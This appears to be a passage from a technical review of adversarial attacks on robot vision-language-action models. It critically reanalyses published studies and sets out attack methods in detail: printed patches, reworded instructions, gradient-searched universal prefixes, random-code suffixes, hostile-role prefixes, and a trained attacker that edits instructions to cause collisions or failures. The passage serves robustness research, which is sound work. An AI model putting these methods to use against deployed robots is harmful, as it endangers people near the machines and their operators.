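where *L* describes how strongly an action changes the scene and α how much an existing error grows from one decision to the next. With α = 1.05 and 50 decisions, a gap at the first decision weighs about 11 times as much as one at the last. A photograph of the starting scene gives the first gap only. The later ones depend on images that do not exist until the robot has moved, and other images recorded during a clean run won't help much, because an attacked robot soon sees something else.

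A closed-loop simulation generates new camera images as the robot moves. It can start two runs from the same position, so that only the attack differs, and software checks the result. It is also fast enough for large samples. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials per LIBERO suite. But their formulation overlays the patch on each camera frame, so a simulated result may leave out glare, poor printing and an arm passing in front of the patch. Results labeled "physical" can also come from simulation. In the tables by Han and colleagues, the label marks patches computed on a model trained with real robot data, but the failure rates beside it, including the 79.3%, come from the LIBERO simulator.

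Hardware trials capture the effects of the printer, lighting, camera angle and motors. They are slow, and people usually have to reset the scene and judge the result. Puthumanaillam and colleagues varied the position of movable objects by about 3 centimetres and 15 degrees between trials, using the same reset rules for normal and altered instructions. A person then labelled the final state from two camera recordings. If the object had fallen or lay somewhere ambiguous, the trial generally counted as a failure for both the original task and the attacker. This rule helps avoid overcounting redirections, but it would inflate a rate that counted only failures of the original task.

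Han and colleagues instead used hardware for a single demonstration. While a Franka arm was moving a slice of bread to a basket, they put the printed patch in view, took it away and put it back. The arm stopped, resumed and stopped again. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, because nothing else changed during the run, but one run is not enough to estimate a success rate.

### Sampling error

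Wang and colleagues ran 50 hardware trials per condition, so 72% stands for 36 successes and 12% for 6. Another 50 trials would probably give slightly different numbers. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, estimates the range of underlying success rates that fit the result:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 58% to 83% for the clean runs and 6% to 24% for the attacked ones. The two ranges are far apart, and the interval for the drop itself, which combines them by Newcombe's method, runs from 42 to 72 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation.

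Wang and colleagues report no trials with an ordinary picture in place of the patch, so part of the 42-point drop might have come from placing any print in front of the robot. In simulations by Han and colleagues, a harmless picture lowered OpenVLA's score by only 16 points on average and 26 on its worst suite. The computed pattern therefore probably caused most of the drop, but results from a simulated patch are weak evidence about an 18-centimetre print on a stand in front of a different robot.

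With 15 trials per condition, the number that Puthumanaillam and colleagues used for each hardware task, the intervals are much wider:

| Successes in 15 trials | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| 8 | 53% | 30% to 75% |
| 12 | 80% | 55% to 93% |

Fifteen trials per condition are enough to show a large drop in a robot's success rate. If a robot succeeds 12 times normally and 3 times under attack, the drop is between 24 and 78 percentage points. If it succeeds 8 times under attack instead, the range runs from a 7-point improvement to a 53-point drop, so the attack might have had no effect. Even if the robot fails all 15 trials, its true success rate could still be one in five. A study needs roughly 100 trials per condition for a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

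Simulated studies can also be small. Wu and colleagues tested each model on 15 episodes per LIBERO suite, so one episode changes a suite's success rate by 6.7 percentage points, and several of the drops they list for single suites are exactly that large. Pooling trials from many tasks narrows the confidence interval, but runs of the same task resemble each other more than runs of different tasks do. The interval's formula treats all runs as independent, so it makes a pooled result look more certain than it is.

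### The controls a sound study needs

Clean runs should use the same model, tasks, starting positions and time limit as the attacked runs. A study also needs control runs with a change of the same size that is not designed to cause failure. The control for a patch is an ordinary picture in the same place, the control for an altered instruction is a random typo of the same length, and the control for a printed sign is a sign with irrelevant words. If an attack does no more damage than its control, its design did not add to the damage.

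Researchers should settle the definition of success before the attack begins, and state how many cases they excluded and why. If they claim that an attack is targeted, they should check how often the robot reaches the attacker's intended outcome when told to, and how often it does so by accident in runs without an attack.

An attack found by search should be tested on material the search did not use. Wu and colleagues trained their instruction editor on seven tasks from each LIBERO suite and tested it on the other three. At a minimum, a patch or an altered instruction should be tested from a new starting position, with several runs if the model's movements involve randomness.

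On hardware, it is better to alternate clean, harmless and attacked trials than to run each kind in a block, because daylight changes and a camera can slip during an afternoon. The person who judges the outcome should not know which kind of trial it was. Puthumanaillam and colleagues hid the history of their search from the annotator. This is fairly easy when the attack is a line of text, but a printed patch shows up in the recording, so someone would have to crop it out before the annotator watches it.

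## Reworded instructions and distorted images compared on the same tasks

Comparing a robot's vulnerability to reworded instructions and to altered camera images is hard when different teams test them on different robots. Wu and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Maryland, tested both on the same robot and the same four tasks. In June 2024 they reported that slight rewording lowered task success by an average of 19.4 percentage points, and slight changes to the images lowered it by an average of 29.1. In most of the individual results, however, rewording lowered success more than the image changes did.

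*On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Xian and colleagues, 2024) has changed a good deal between versions. The first version, published in February 2024, reported results for three robots. The June revision concentrated on VIMA. The current version, posted in March 2025, covers two robots and describes the whole project differently. All the robots were simulated.

### The formula and the experiment

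VIMA learned by copying demonstrations. Training set its parameters θ to the values that made the demonstrated actions most likely:

θ* = arg max Σₖ Σₜ log *P*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *i*ₖ; θ),

with one term for every step *t* of every demonstration *k*. The attack formula of Wu and colleagues takes the same sum for a single task, keeps θ* fixed and looks for the instruction that makes the sum as small as possible. It may search only the perturbation set, meaning the instructions within the distance ε of the original. The attack is training run backwards, with the sentence as the part that changes.

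The formula adds up scores for the correct actions in a recorded demonstration, so it leaves out the situations the robot would reach after a mistake. It also counts a wording as damaging if it leads the robot to solve the task by another good route. The result depends on the distance measure and the limit ε, and Wu and colleagues specify neither. They give no matching formula for images.

Wu and colleagues tried four kinds of rewording instead of using a search. Their code page notes that they generated the rewordings with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Simple rephrasing changes the sentence structure, while extended rephrasing expands the request to more than 50 words. Adjective replacement substitutes synonyms for words describing colours, patterns and shapes, and noun replacement does the same for object names.

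These categories overlap. The sample noun replacement turns a "red swirl block" into a "crimson whirligig structure", which also changes the colour word, and the sample simple rephrasing replaces nearly every word. The requests for new adjectives and nouns also specified redundant detail, which made the sentences longer. A difference between two rows of results therefore can't safely be attributed to nouns or adjectives alone.

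The nine image changes fall into three groups:

- **Image quality:** blur, random noise, and a filter that turns one colour channel up to its maximum.
- **Geometry:** shifting the picture by 5% of its size, rotating it by up to 2 degrees, cropping 2% from the border and enlarging the rest, and distorting it by pulling in the corners by a similar amount.
- **False objects:** a white rectangle in the camera image, or a rectangle in the segmentation map.

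A segmentation map is a second image that labels each pixel with the number of the object it belongs to. The VIMA-Bench simulator supplies an error-free map, which VIMA uses to find objects. The false rectangle in the map has the number of an object already on the table.

Two of the four tasks need a single step. Visual Manipulation asks the robot to put one object into another, and Scene Understanding asks for the object with a certain texture in a picture of the scene. The other two need several steps. In Sweep without Exceeding, the robot sweeps a given number of objects into a marked area without crossing a line. In Pick in order then Restore, it puts an object into one or more containers in turn and then returns it to where it started. Wu and colleagues tested each change on 150 scenarios per task, at the easiest of the benchmark's four levels. Jiang and colleagues explain that at this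 level VIMA has seen every prompt word for word in training, so any reworded prompt differs from the ones it was trained on.

The results below are percentages of tasks completed. The last column, calculated from the others, is the average drop over the four tasks, in percentage points.

| Change | Visual Manipulation | Scene Understanding | Sweep without Exceeding | Pick in order then Restore | Average drop |
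|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 48.0 | – |
| Simple rephrasing | 76.7 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 16.0 | 15.0 |
| Extended rephrasing | 66.0 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| New adjectives | 66.7 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 10.7 | 20.3 |
| New nouns | 66.7 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Blur | 98.7 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 39.3 | 2.4 |
| Noise | 98.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 17.3 | 8.4 |
| Colour filter | 96.7 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
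| Shift | 90.0 | 99.3 | 88.7 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| Rotation | 13.3 | 5.3 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 68.5 |
| Cropping | 16.7 | 6.7 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 67.5 |
| Distortion | 12.0 | 6.7 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 68.5 |
| False object in map | 68.0 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 |
| White rectangle in image | 96.7 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 34.0 | 4.7 |

### Why VIMA stumbles over other words

On Visual Manipulation, rewording the instructions cut the success rate from 98.7% to between 66.0% and 76.7%. In one failure that Wu and colleagues illustrate, the rewording mostly just moved the description of a striped letter from before the noun to after it. The arm picked up the wrong object and put it in the wrong place.

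Extended sentences, new adjectives and new nouns did almost the same damage. With 150 scenarios, 66.0% and 66.7% differ by a single scenario, and the 95% interval around 66.7% runs from about 59% to 74%. Simple rephrasing may well be the mildest of the four, as Wu and colleagues conclude, but the differences among the other three are too small to rank them.

They also tested a rule that selected, from the available changes, one that disrupted the robot while keeping the input similar to the original. This is the closest they come to solving their own formula. On Visual Manipulation, rewordings chosen this way lowered VIMA's success rate to 50.0%. If the four rewordings caused failures independently, VIMA would succeed under all of them in only about 23% of scenarios (0.767 × 0.660 × 0.667 × 0.667). Because the measured rate was higher, the same scenarios probably fail under several wordings,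 although the rule also considered similarity and may not always have chosen the most damaging one.

Rewording did more harm when the objects were unfamiliar. On Visual Manipulation, VIMA's average success rate across the four rewordings was 69.0% for objects seen in training and 49.3% for unfamiliar objects, the latter down from 95.0% with the original wording.

These results seem to conflict with an earlier test by Jiang and colleagues, who masked or swapped words in VIMA's prompts at random and found only a minor decrease in performance. They credited this to the pre-trained language model that encodes the prompt. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues' prompts showed the objects as pictures, so the most important information survived, whereas Wu and colleagues described the objects in words and then changed those words.

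The reworded instructions kept most of their meaning. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues gave a GPT-based agent 30 examples of original and reworded instructions, then asked it to reconstruct the originals of new rewordings. With the reconstructed instructions, VIMA completed between 86% and 92% of the Visual Manipulation tasks, compared with 98% with the originals, across 50 scenarios each. Reconstruction was easy because VIMA's instructions follow a fixed pattern and use a small vocabulary, but the agent could hardly have rebuilt so many of them if the rewordings had lost the meaning. VIMA failed on the reworded instructions mostly because it had learned a narrow range of phrasings.

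### Where the 29.1 points come from

Rotation, cropping and distortion each lowered VIMA's performance by about 68 points, while none of the other six image changes lowered it by more than about 24. The average drop across all nine changes is 29.1 points. Without rotation, cropping and distortion, the average is 9.6 points, about half the drop from rewording the instructions.

An average over a list of attacks depends on what its authors put on the list. Rotation, cropping and distortion produce nearly the same success rates on every task, so they may well be one weakness counted three times. If Wu and colleagues had tested rotation and skipped the other two, the average drop would have been 18.0 points, and rewording would have come out as slightly more dangerous. If they had averaged within the groups for quality, geometry and false objects before averaging the groups, the result would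 have been 24.8. (Their text gives a drop of 8.5 points for false objects, but the two rows in their own table average 14.4.)

The reversal holds without Pick in order then Restore, a task VIMA fails half the time anyway. Over the other three tasks, rewording lowers the success rate by 13.4 points and the six milder image changes lower it by 5.2. The reversal also appears in the February 2024 data of Wu and colleagues, which include a different third task and stronger geometric changes. In those data, VIMA's drop at the easiest level is 20.1 points for rewording, 41.7 for all nine image changes, and 14.0 for the image changes without rotation, cropping and distortion.

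VIMA tolerates blur and noise because the simulator gives it perfect outlines of the objects whatever the state of the image, so its results don't show that robots in general cope better with bad images than with unusual words. Instruct2Act has to find the objects in the camera image with SAM. In the February tests, blur, noise and the colour filter cut its success on Visual Manipulation from 47.4% to an average of 12.1%, while VIMA stayed at 100%. Averaged over three tasks, those changes in image quality lowered Instruct2Act's success by 25.7 points, and rewording lowered it by 22.3. A physical robot doesn't have perfect outlines either, so on this point it would probably behave more like Instruct2Act.

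### A misled model or a misaligned camera

Rotating the image by 2 degrees, which a person would barely notice, causes nearly nine tasks in ten to fail. The simplest explanation is that VIMA has learned to match each place in the picture to a place on the table. If the picture rotates but the table doesn't, the model will send the gripper to the wrong spot even when it recognises every object correctly. Any robot with a fixed camera and no way to check the camera's alignment would have the same problem, with or without a language model.

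Some of the evidence fits this. Rotation did about the same damage to VIMA's performance on Visual Manipulation tasks whether the objects were familiar (13.3% completed), in new combinations (14.0%) or unfamiliar (14.7%). If the model had trouble recognising rotated objects, unfamiliar ones should have lowered success further, as they did with rewording. VIMA also kept about half its success on Sweep without Exceeding. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the order of the task's steps not mattering, but Visual Manipulation and Scene Understanding have only one step and suffered far more. A better explanation seems to be that a sweeping movement that is slightly off can still push an object into the marked area.

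A misaligned camera less easily explains the size of the errors. If the picture covers the whole table, half a metre by one metre, rotating it 2 degrees about the centre moves an object 20 centimetres from the centre by 7 millimetres, and one in the far corner by about 2 centimetres. Shifting the picture by 5% moves every object by 2.5 centimetres along the short side of the table or 5 along the long side. If misplaced objects were the only problem, the shift should have lowered VIMA's score more than the rotation did, but on Visual Manipulation the shift lowered it by 8.7 points and the rotation by 85.4.

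Comparing the February and June versions of the paper raises the same doubt. In February, Wu and colleagues rotated the image by up to 10 degrees, and VIMA completed 2.0% of the Visual Manipulation tasks. In June they rotated it by 2 degrees, and VIMA completed 13.3%. Reducing the rotation to one-fifth should have let VIMA complete far more of the tasks.

Wu and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, to compare the internal vectors that VIMA computes for its actions with and without each change. On Visual Manipulation, the similarity was 0.88 for the shift and 0.29 for the rotation. A small correction to the target position might be expected to leave the vectors more alike than that, so the changes may have misled the model. However, cosine similarity cannot be converted into a distance in centimetres.

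The cause could also lie in the image processing. Shifting a picture can move whole pixels, but rotating, enlarging or distorting it requires computing new pixel values, often by blending neighbouring ones. Blending does little harm to a photograph, but the values in a segmentation map are object numbers, so blending 4 and 8 could produce 6, which may be the number of a different object. If the processing blended the map this way, VIMA would have received wrong information about where objects were. Wu and colleagues do not describe how they processed the map for these changes, so this is only a guess.

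That explanation would not account for the results of Instruct2Act, which finds objects itself and converts their positions with a fixed matrix. In February, its success on Visual Manipulation fell from 47.4% to 4.8% with rotation, 12.7% with cropping and 0.0% with distortion. With a 10-degree rotation, an object that is 20 centimetres from the centre appears about 3.5 centimetres away from its true position, enough to make many grasps miss. But shifting the image only lowered success to 45.6%, even though the fixed matrix cannot correct for a shift either.

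An extra experiment would separate the explanations by rotating the picture, letting VIMA choose its gripping and releasing poses, and then rotating those poses back by the same angle before the arm moves. If VIMA's success rate recovers, it found the objects correctly and the rotation broke only the match between picture and table. If not, the rotation disturbed the model or the map it relies on.

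Under either explanation, a camera knocked out of place is a real risk for robot operators, and Wu and colleagues note that such deviations are common when people install sensors. An attacker would need physical access to the camera or access to its images before they reach the model. Models newer than VIMA, which dates from 2022, are sensitive too. *Libero-plus*, a 2025 analysis of VLAs, varied object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, wording, lighting, background and sensor noise, and reported extreme sensitivity to factors including camera viewpoint and starting position.

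### What counts as a small change

The formula requires a way to judge which instructions are close to the original. In June 2024, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each instruction before and after rewording. On Visual Manipulation, simple rephrasing received a similarity score of 0.793, extended rephrasing 0.626 and noun replacement 0.093. VIMA nevertheless performed about equally well with extended rephrasing and noun replacement.

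The scores look like shares of yes-or-no verdicts, since 0.793 is 119 out of 150 and 0.093 is 14 out of 150. Most of the other 136 noun replacements must still have kept enough of the meaning for a competent listener, because the GPT-based agent reconstructed the originals of such sentences well enough for VIMA to complete 86% of its tasks. The low score therefore reflects the judge at least as much as the rewording. If the replacements had changed the meaning, they would fall outside any sensible perturbation set, and a robot that did something else could have been following its instructions.

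The judge is also a language model, and an attacker would care more about how people understand the instruction. It would be better to show several people the reworded instruction and the scene, and ask them which object they would pick up and where they would put it. The scene matters because it can make a strange phrase clear. Most people would take "crimson whirligig structure" to mean a red swirled block if that were the only one on the table, but they might not if there were also a red spinning top.

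For images, Wu and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns and equals 1 for identical pictures. On Visual Manipulation, VIMA completed 98.0% of the tasks with the noisy picture, which scored 0.055, but only 13.3% with the rotated picture, which scored 0.882. They take this as a sign that the most effective attacks can be the least visible. That is true, but the index doesn't measure whether the picture still lines up with the table. For a robot's camera image, measuring the shift in centimetres on the table would be more informative.

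The similarity index barely changes when a false object is added to the segmentation map. It stays at 0.999, presumably because it compares the camera images, which this attack doesn't alter. But the false object is a rectangle that overwrites between 1% and 9% of the map VIMA uses to locate objects. Someone watching the camera feed would see nothing wrong, though an attacker could only make this change from inside the software.

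### Three headlines from one project

| Version | Robots | Headline drop in task success |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | KnowNo, VIMA, Instruct2Act | 21.2 points for rewording, 30.2 for image changes |
| June 2024 | VIMA | 19.4 points for rewording, 29.1 for image changes |
| March 2025 | VIMA, Instruct2Act | 22.2 points for VIMA, 14.6 for Instruct2Act |

The February headline compares different groups of systems. KnowNo is a planner that reads a written description of the table and takes no images, so it could not contribute to the 30.2 figure. It normally asks a person for help when it is unsure what to do, but Wu and colleagues removed that step and had it take the action to which its language model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, assigned the highest probability. It completed 44% of its tasks with the original wording, 32.0% with new adjectives and 15.3% with new nouns, while simple and extended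 rephrasing made little difference. The version of KnowNo that asks for help might have asked what the strange noun meant.

The February results also included a fifth kind of rewording, "stealth" rephrasing. The researchers requested sentences that look equivalent to a person but mean something different or even opposite. KnowNo's success rate fell to 18.7%. That number is hard to interpret, because a robot that correctly follows an instruction whose meaning has changed will fail the original task. The June results do not include stealth rephrasing.

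Rewording instructions lowered VIMA's score on Visual Manipulation by 15.5 points in the February runs and 29.7 points in the June runs, at the same level of difficulty. The February runs allowed up to five attempts at a task. If the June runs allowed fewer, that would explain part of the difference. The list of rewordings had also changed.

Only the February version tests changes to words and images together. On Visual Manipulation, VIMA completed an average of 84.5% of the tasks with rewording alone, 81.3% with a shifted picture alone, and 67.2% with both. If the two changes caused failures independently, the expected success rate would be 68.7%, so combining them did not make either more harmful. Combining rewording with a false object in the map gave a similar result. With both rewording and noise, success was 89.1%, higher than with rewording alone. Noise is unlikely to have helped,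 so differences of four or five points between conditions in these tables deserve little trust.

By March 2025, Wu and colleagues had stopped presenting the changes as attacks. They described them as "slight input variations" that robots should be able to handle, and gave one figure per robot instead of separate figures for words and images. The group's project page still carried the same figures in August 2026. The new description fits the experiments better, since the researchers did not search for the most damaging wording or aim for a particular outcome. Readers also no longer get the impression that robots are more vulnerable to changed images than to changed words.

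In the new figures, Instruct2Act lost fewer points than VIMA (14.6 against 22.2), but it also started from a much lower success rate, so the smaller drop does not show that it is more robust. In the February tests, with unchanged inputs, it completed 47.4%, 39.6% and 23.0% of the trials on its three tasks, an average of 36.7%. A drop of 14.6 points from that average would remove about 40% of its successes, while VIMA's drop removed about a quarter if its clean rates were the same as in June. Instruct2Act's low rate was partly a result of preparing it for the test, since its original code completed 65.1% of Visual Manipulation tasks in February, and this fell to 47.4% after the researchers changed the code to accept instructions entirely in words.

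### Do errors grow with the square of a task's length?

Wu and colleagues present their bound on compounding errors as the probability of a mistake. The bound grows with the square of a task's length, so if it were a probability, doubling the length would make a mistake about four times as likely.

That is wrong. If errors are independent and each step has a chance δ of one, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is

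1 − (1 − δ)^*T*,

which never exceeds δ*T*. Doubling the length of a task at most doubles this chance. Only the total cost of errors can grow with the square. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this kind for imitation learning in 2010. If a robot that copies an expert errs with probability δ per step in the situations the expert would meet, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most δ*T*².

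With an error rate of 1% per step, the quantities compare like this:

| Steps | Chance of at least one error | Expected wrong steps if the robot never recovers | Bound δ*T*(*T* + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 50.5 |
| 200 | 87% | 114 | 201 |

The bound is close to the true worst case for short tasks, but at 200 steps it is 201 wrong steps, which is more than the task contains. VIMA-Bench scores each task as a success or failure, so the relevant column is the chance of at least one error. The number of wrong steps matters more when each one does separate damage, for instance when a mobile robot keeps driving after it has left its route.

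A second problem, which Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that the argument assumes situations like those in the training data, and a reworded instruction falls outside them. They reply that this only raises δ. But the instruction stays the same for the whole task, so the errors are not independent. A robot that takes "violet receptacle" to mean the wrong container at its first step will probably do so again at its third.

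Noun replacement cut VIMA's success on Pick in order then Restore from 48.0% to 8.7%, a far steeper fall than on any other task. Repeated errors would explain most of this fall, but not quite all of it. The task has two containers to visit, so it takes three moves. On Visual Manipulation, which takes one move, noun replacement left VIMA with 67.6% of its original success. If it reduced success by the same proportion at each of three moves, success on Pick in order then Restore would fall to 48.0 × 0.676³ = 14.8%, slightly above the 95% interval of about 5% to 14% for the observed 8.7%.

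The remainder may come from missing instructions rather than accumulating errors. Wu and colleagues observe that rewording tended to drop crucial steps from this task's instructions. In June, GPT-4-Turbo accepted only 10 of the 150 noun replacements as equivalent, and 9 of the simple rephrasings. If the instruction leaves out the second container, the robot will fail however carefully it works. The steepest fall in the rewording results is therefore the least reliable evidence about the effect of rewording that preserves meaning.

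Changing the image leaves the instruction intact, so it is a cleaner test than rewording. Noise lowered success on Visual Manipulation from 98.7% to 98.0%. If each of the three moves in Pick in order then Restore carried the same small added risk, success on that task would drop from 48.0% to about 47%, but it fell to 17.3%. The colour filter and the white rectangle produced the same pattern. Task length alone can't explain these differences, because Sweep without Exceeding also takes several steps and noise lowered its success by only two points. To restore the object, VIMA has to track which container it came from while the scene changes, and a disturbance that barely affects a single move may be enough to disrupt that tracking.

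## Instructions searched for to make the robot fail

An attacker can search for the most damaging instruction instead of rewording instructions by fixed recipes, as Wu and colleagues did with VIMA. The attacker changes the instruction, measures how much worse the robot does, keeps the change if it did harm, and repeats. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's internals to choose which words to try next. With black-box access, the attacker has to test each change by having the robot attempt the task, usually in simulation.

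### Search with access to the model

Trying every wording is hopeless. Suppose the attacker adds 25 tokens in front of an instruction and the vocabulary holds 32,000 tokens. There are 800,000 ways to replace just one of the 25, and each would need its own run of the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from 2023 for jailbreaking chatbots, narrows the choice:

1. Start with random tokens and define a loss, a number that falls as the model's output moves away from the correct one.
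2. Write each added token as a list of zeros with a single one at its place in the vocabulary, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that list. The gradient estimates how much the loss would change with any other token in that position.
3. Run the model on a sample of the most promising replacements, because the estimates are rough.
4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss and go back to step 2.

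Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Intermediate Features in Adversarial Attacks*, used this search on VIMA to look for a universal prefix, a string that makes the robot fail whatever instruction follows it. They argue that plain GCG works poorly here because VIMA's last component, the action decoder, turns a continuous internal result into a choice among fixed positions and angles. If the positions are a centimetre apart and the added words shift the intended grip by 3 millimetres, the robot may well choose the same position as before. A loss based on that choice then stays the same, so it gives the search no indication of progress.

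In practice, the GCG attacks they compared used the probabilities that VIMA assigns to the positions, which do change gradually, but very little when the model is confident. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to its own score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. A search that starts from a confident, correct model therefore has little gradient to follow.

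Zhao and colleagues measured the effect before the action decoder instead:

*L*_continuous = −‖*D*(*p*ₐ ⊕ *p*, *h*) − *D*(*p*, *h*)‖².

Here *p* is the instruction, *p*ₐ the prefix placed in front of it, *h* the history of the task and *D* the continuous vector from which the decoder picks an action. The loss falls as the two vectors move apart. A second loss does the same for the outputs of the self-attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. The search minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Zhao and colleagues call this adversarial distillation. In ordinary distillation, one network is trained to match another's internal values, whereas this search pushes a network away from its own normal values.

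They computed the prefix on a single demonstration of Visual Manipulation and tested it on 13 VIMA-Bench tasks at the easiest level, with 150 scenarios per task and three repeats. Their attack success rate is the share of runs in which the robot failed. The table shows this rate for seven tasks with a 25-token prefix.

| Task | Random prefix | GCG | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Manipulation | 0.7% | 32.4% | 81.8% |
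| Scene Understanding | 0.9% | 24.7% | 75.1% |
| Rotate | 0.4% | 26.7% | 63.8% |
| Same Shape | 7.8% | 77.3% | 98.4% |
| Pick in order then Restore | 46.0% | 48.7% | 46.4% |
| Twist | 84.7% | 76.7% | 85.6% |
| Rearrange | 28.2% | 48.2% | 13.8% |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 20.8% | 35.3% | 47.1% |

There are no runs without a prefix, but the random prefix is a good control, and the headline figure of 47.1% is less impressive when compared with it. The computed prefix added 26.3 points to the failure rate, and about 90% of that increase comes from four tasks: Visual Manipulation, Scene Understanding, Rotate and Same Shape. On the other nine tasks the average increase was 3.6 points, and on Rearrange the robot failed less often with the computed prefix than with the random one. The prefix is universal in the sense that it can precede any instruction, but it does not work on every task.

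The random prefix also helps explain the rewording results. Its 25 meaningless tokens hardly affected Visual Manipulation, while new nouns had reduced VIMA's successes on that task by about a third. The prefix left the original instruction in place, and the prompts in this experiment also contained pictures of the objects.

A comparison of losses partly supports the argument about discrete actions. With a 25-token prefix, the robot failed 34% of the time when the search used the final probabilities, 51% when it used the continuous vector, and 47% when it used the self-attention layers as well as the vector. With 48 tokens, the longest prefix, the corresponding rates were 51%, 53% and 69%. Avoiding the action decoder therefore raised the failure rate by 17 percentage points with 25 tokens but by only 2 with 48, where adding the self-attention layers raised it by another 16.

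These experiments all ran in simulation, with full access to a model from 2022. A prefix computed on one version of VIMA also worked on a smaller version, so an attacker may not need the exact weights. The prefix is a string of word fragments from several languages that anyone reading the instruction would notice, so an attacker would have to insert it after the operator has finished typing.

### Planners and OpenVLA

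Planners can be attacked with the same kind of search. *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models* (2024) describes untargeted and targeted attacks on language-model planners and a dataset for testing them. GCG is slow, so the attack shortens the search by starting from a suffix chosen to suit the target task. The success measure uses BLIP2, a vision-language model. The study reports a higher success rate for its own method and concludes that these planners make fragile decisions. The results cover only the planner's decisions, and a robot's other software might still have rejected a bad plan or failed to carry it out.

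Yan and colleagues ran text attacks on a fine-tuned OpenVLA in 2025, as part of VLA-Fool. Besides plain GCG, they tried four searches that each favoured one kind of substitution, and three additions that needed no search. Their results don't include a clean run, so the first row below gives the clean failure rates for OpenVLA listed in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The averages cover the four suites.

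| Change to the instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate study) | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| GCG, any token | 73.8% | 80.0% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Search for vaguer object names | 50.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 74.1% |
| Search for other colours, sizes or materials | 33.3% | 83.3% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| Search for looser positions or quantities | 40.5% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 42.6% |
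| Search for negations and comparisons | 36.7% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 75.0% | 50.9% |
| Suffix that cancels the instruction | 69.1% | 53.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| Suffix of random code | 69.1% | 76.7% | 100% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Prefix that assigns a hostile role | 23.8% | 63.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 40.5% |

(For looser positions and for negations, Yan and colleagues print averages of 39.88% and 52.32%, which do not match their own suite figures.)

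The strongest attack in the table was a suffix of random code, which needed no search and no access to the model. It did at least as much damage as GCG, so an attacker on OpenVLA would gain little from computing gradients. Yan and colleagues attribute the effect to how the model splits such strings into tokens. It may also depend on position, since a random prefix barely affected VIMA on its simpler tasks. OpenVLA generates its movements right after the prompt, so a suffix comes between the instruction and the movement.

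The weaker attacks may have had no effect on LIBERO-Long, where OpenVLA fails almost half the time without an attack. Most of the reported percentages are consistent with samples of 42 runs on Spatial and Goal, 30 on Object and 24 on Long. With 24 runs, a failure rate of 75% has a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 88%, so the ranking of the attacks within a suite is uncertain.

Changes in meaning are a bigger problem than sample size. As with stealth rephrasing, changing a colour or adding "not" gives the robot a different order, and obeying that order counts as a failure. Yan and colleagues found that failures rose as the altered sentence became less similar to the original. They take this as evidence of growing misalignment between words and images, but a robot that understood every word would show the same trend.

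### SABER: a trained attacker

Xiyang Wu, who also led the rewording study on VIMA, and colleagues presented SABER in March 2026. It relies on experience rather than gradients. The attacker is a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which edits the instruction with three sets of tools. Character tools introduce typing errors, token tools replace, remove or add words, and prompt tools insert a clause, such as an extra condition. Each tool first finds a place to edit, then makes the edit. The attacker may use the tools up to four times and change at most 200 characters.

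For each training example, the simulator first runs the robot on the original instruction and stores the result. The attacker edits the instruction, the robot tries again from the same task, and the attacker receives the reward

*R* = *R*_O − λ*P*.

*P* is a penalty that grows with the number of tool calls and changed characters, and λ sets its weight. *R*_O depends on the objective, and Wu and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of three:

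- **Task failure:** *R*_O is 1 if the robot succeeded with the original instruction and failed with the edited one, and 0 otherwise.
- **Longer action sequences:** *R*_O rises with the number of extra steps.
- **Constraint violations:** *R*_O rises with additional collisions, excessive force, joints pushed past their limits and abnormally large movements.

Training began with examples of tool use collected with GPT-5-mini. The attacker then made several attempts at each task, and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO made the attempts that earned higher rewards than the others more likely. The robot's model stayed fixed, and the attacker had no access to its internals. However, the attacker needed a simulator in which to run that model repeatedly, which is much more access than the single conversation BadRobot's attacker has.

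Wu and colleagues trained the attackers only against π0.5, the successor to π0, and then tested them on π0.5 and five other VLAs: π0, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, X-VLA, InternVLA-M1 and DeepThinkVLA. The table shows results averaged across all six models.

| LIBERO suite | Task success, original → edited | Length of action sequence | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% → 86.7% | × 1.95 | × 1.06 |
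| Object | 97.8% → 88.9% | × 1.44 | × 0.99 |
| Goal | 100% → 51.1% | × 2.56 | × 2.59 |
| Long | 82.2% → 66.7% | × 1.15 | × 1.39 |
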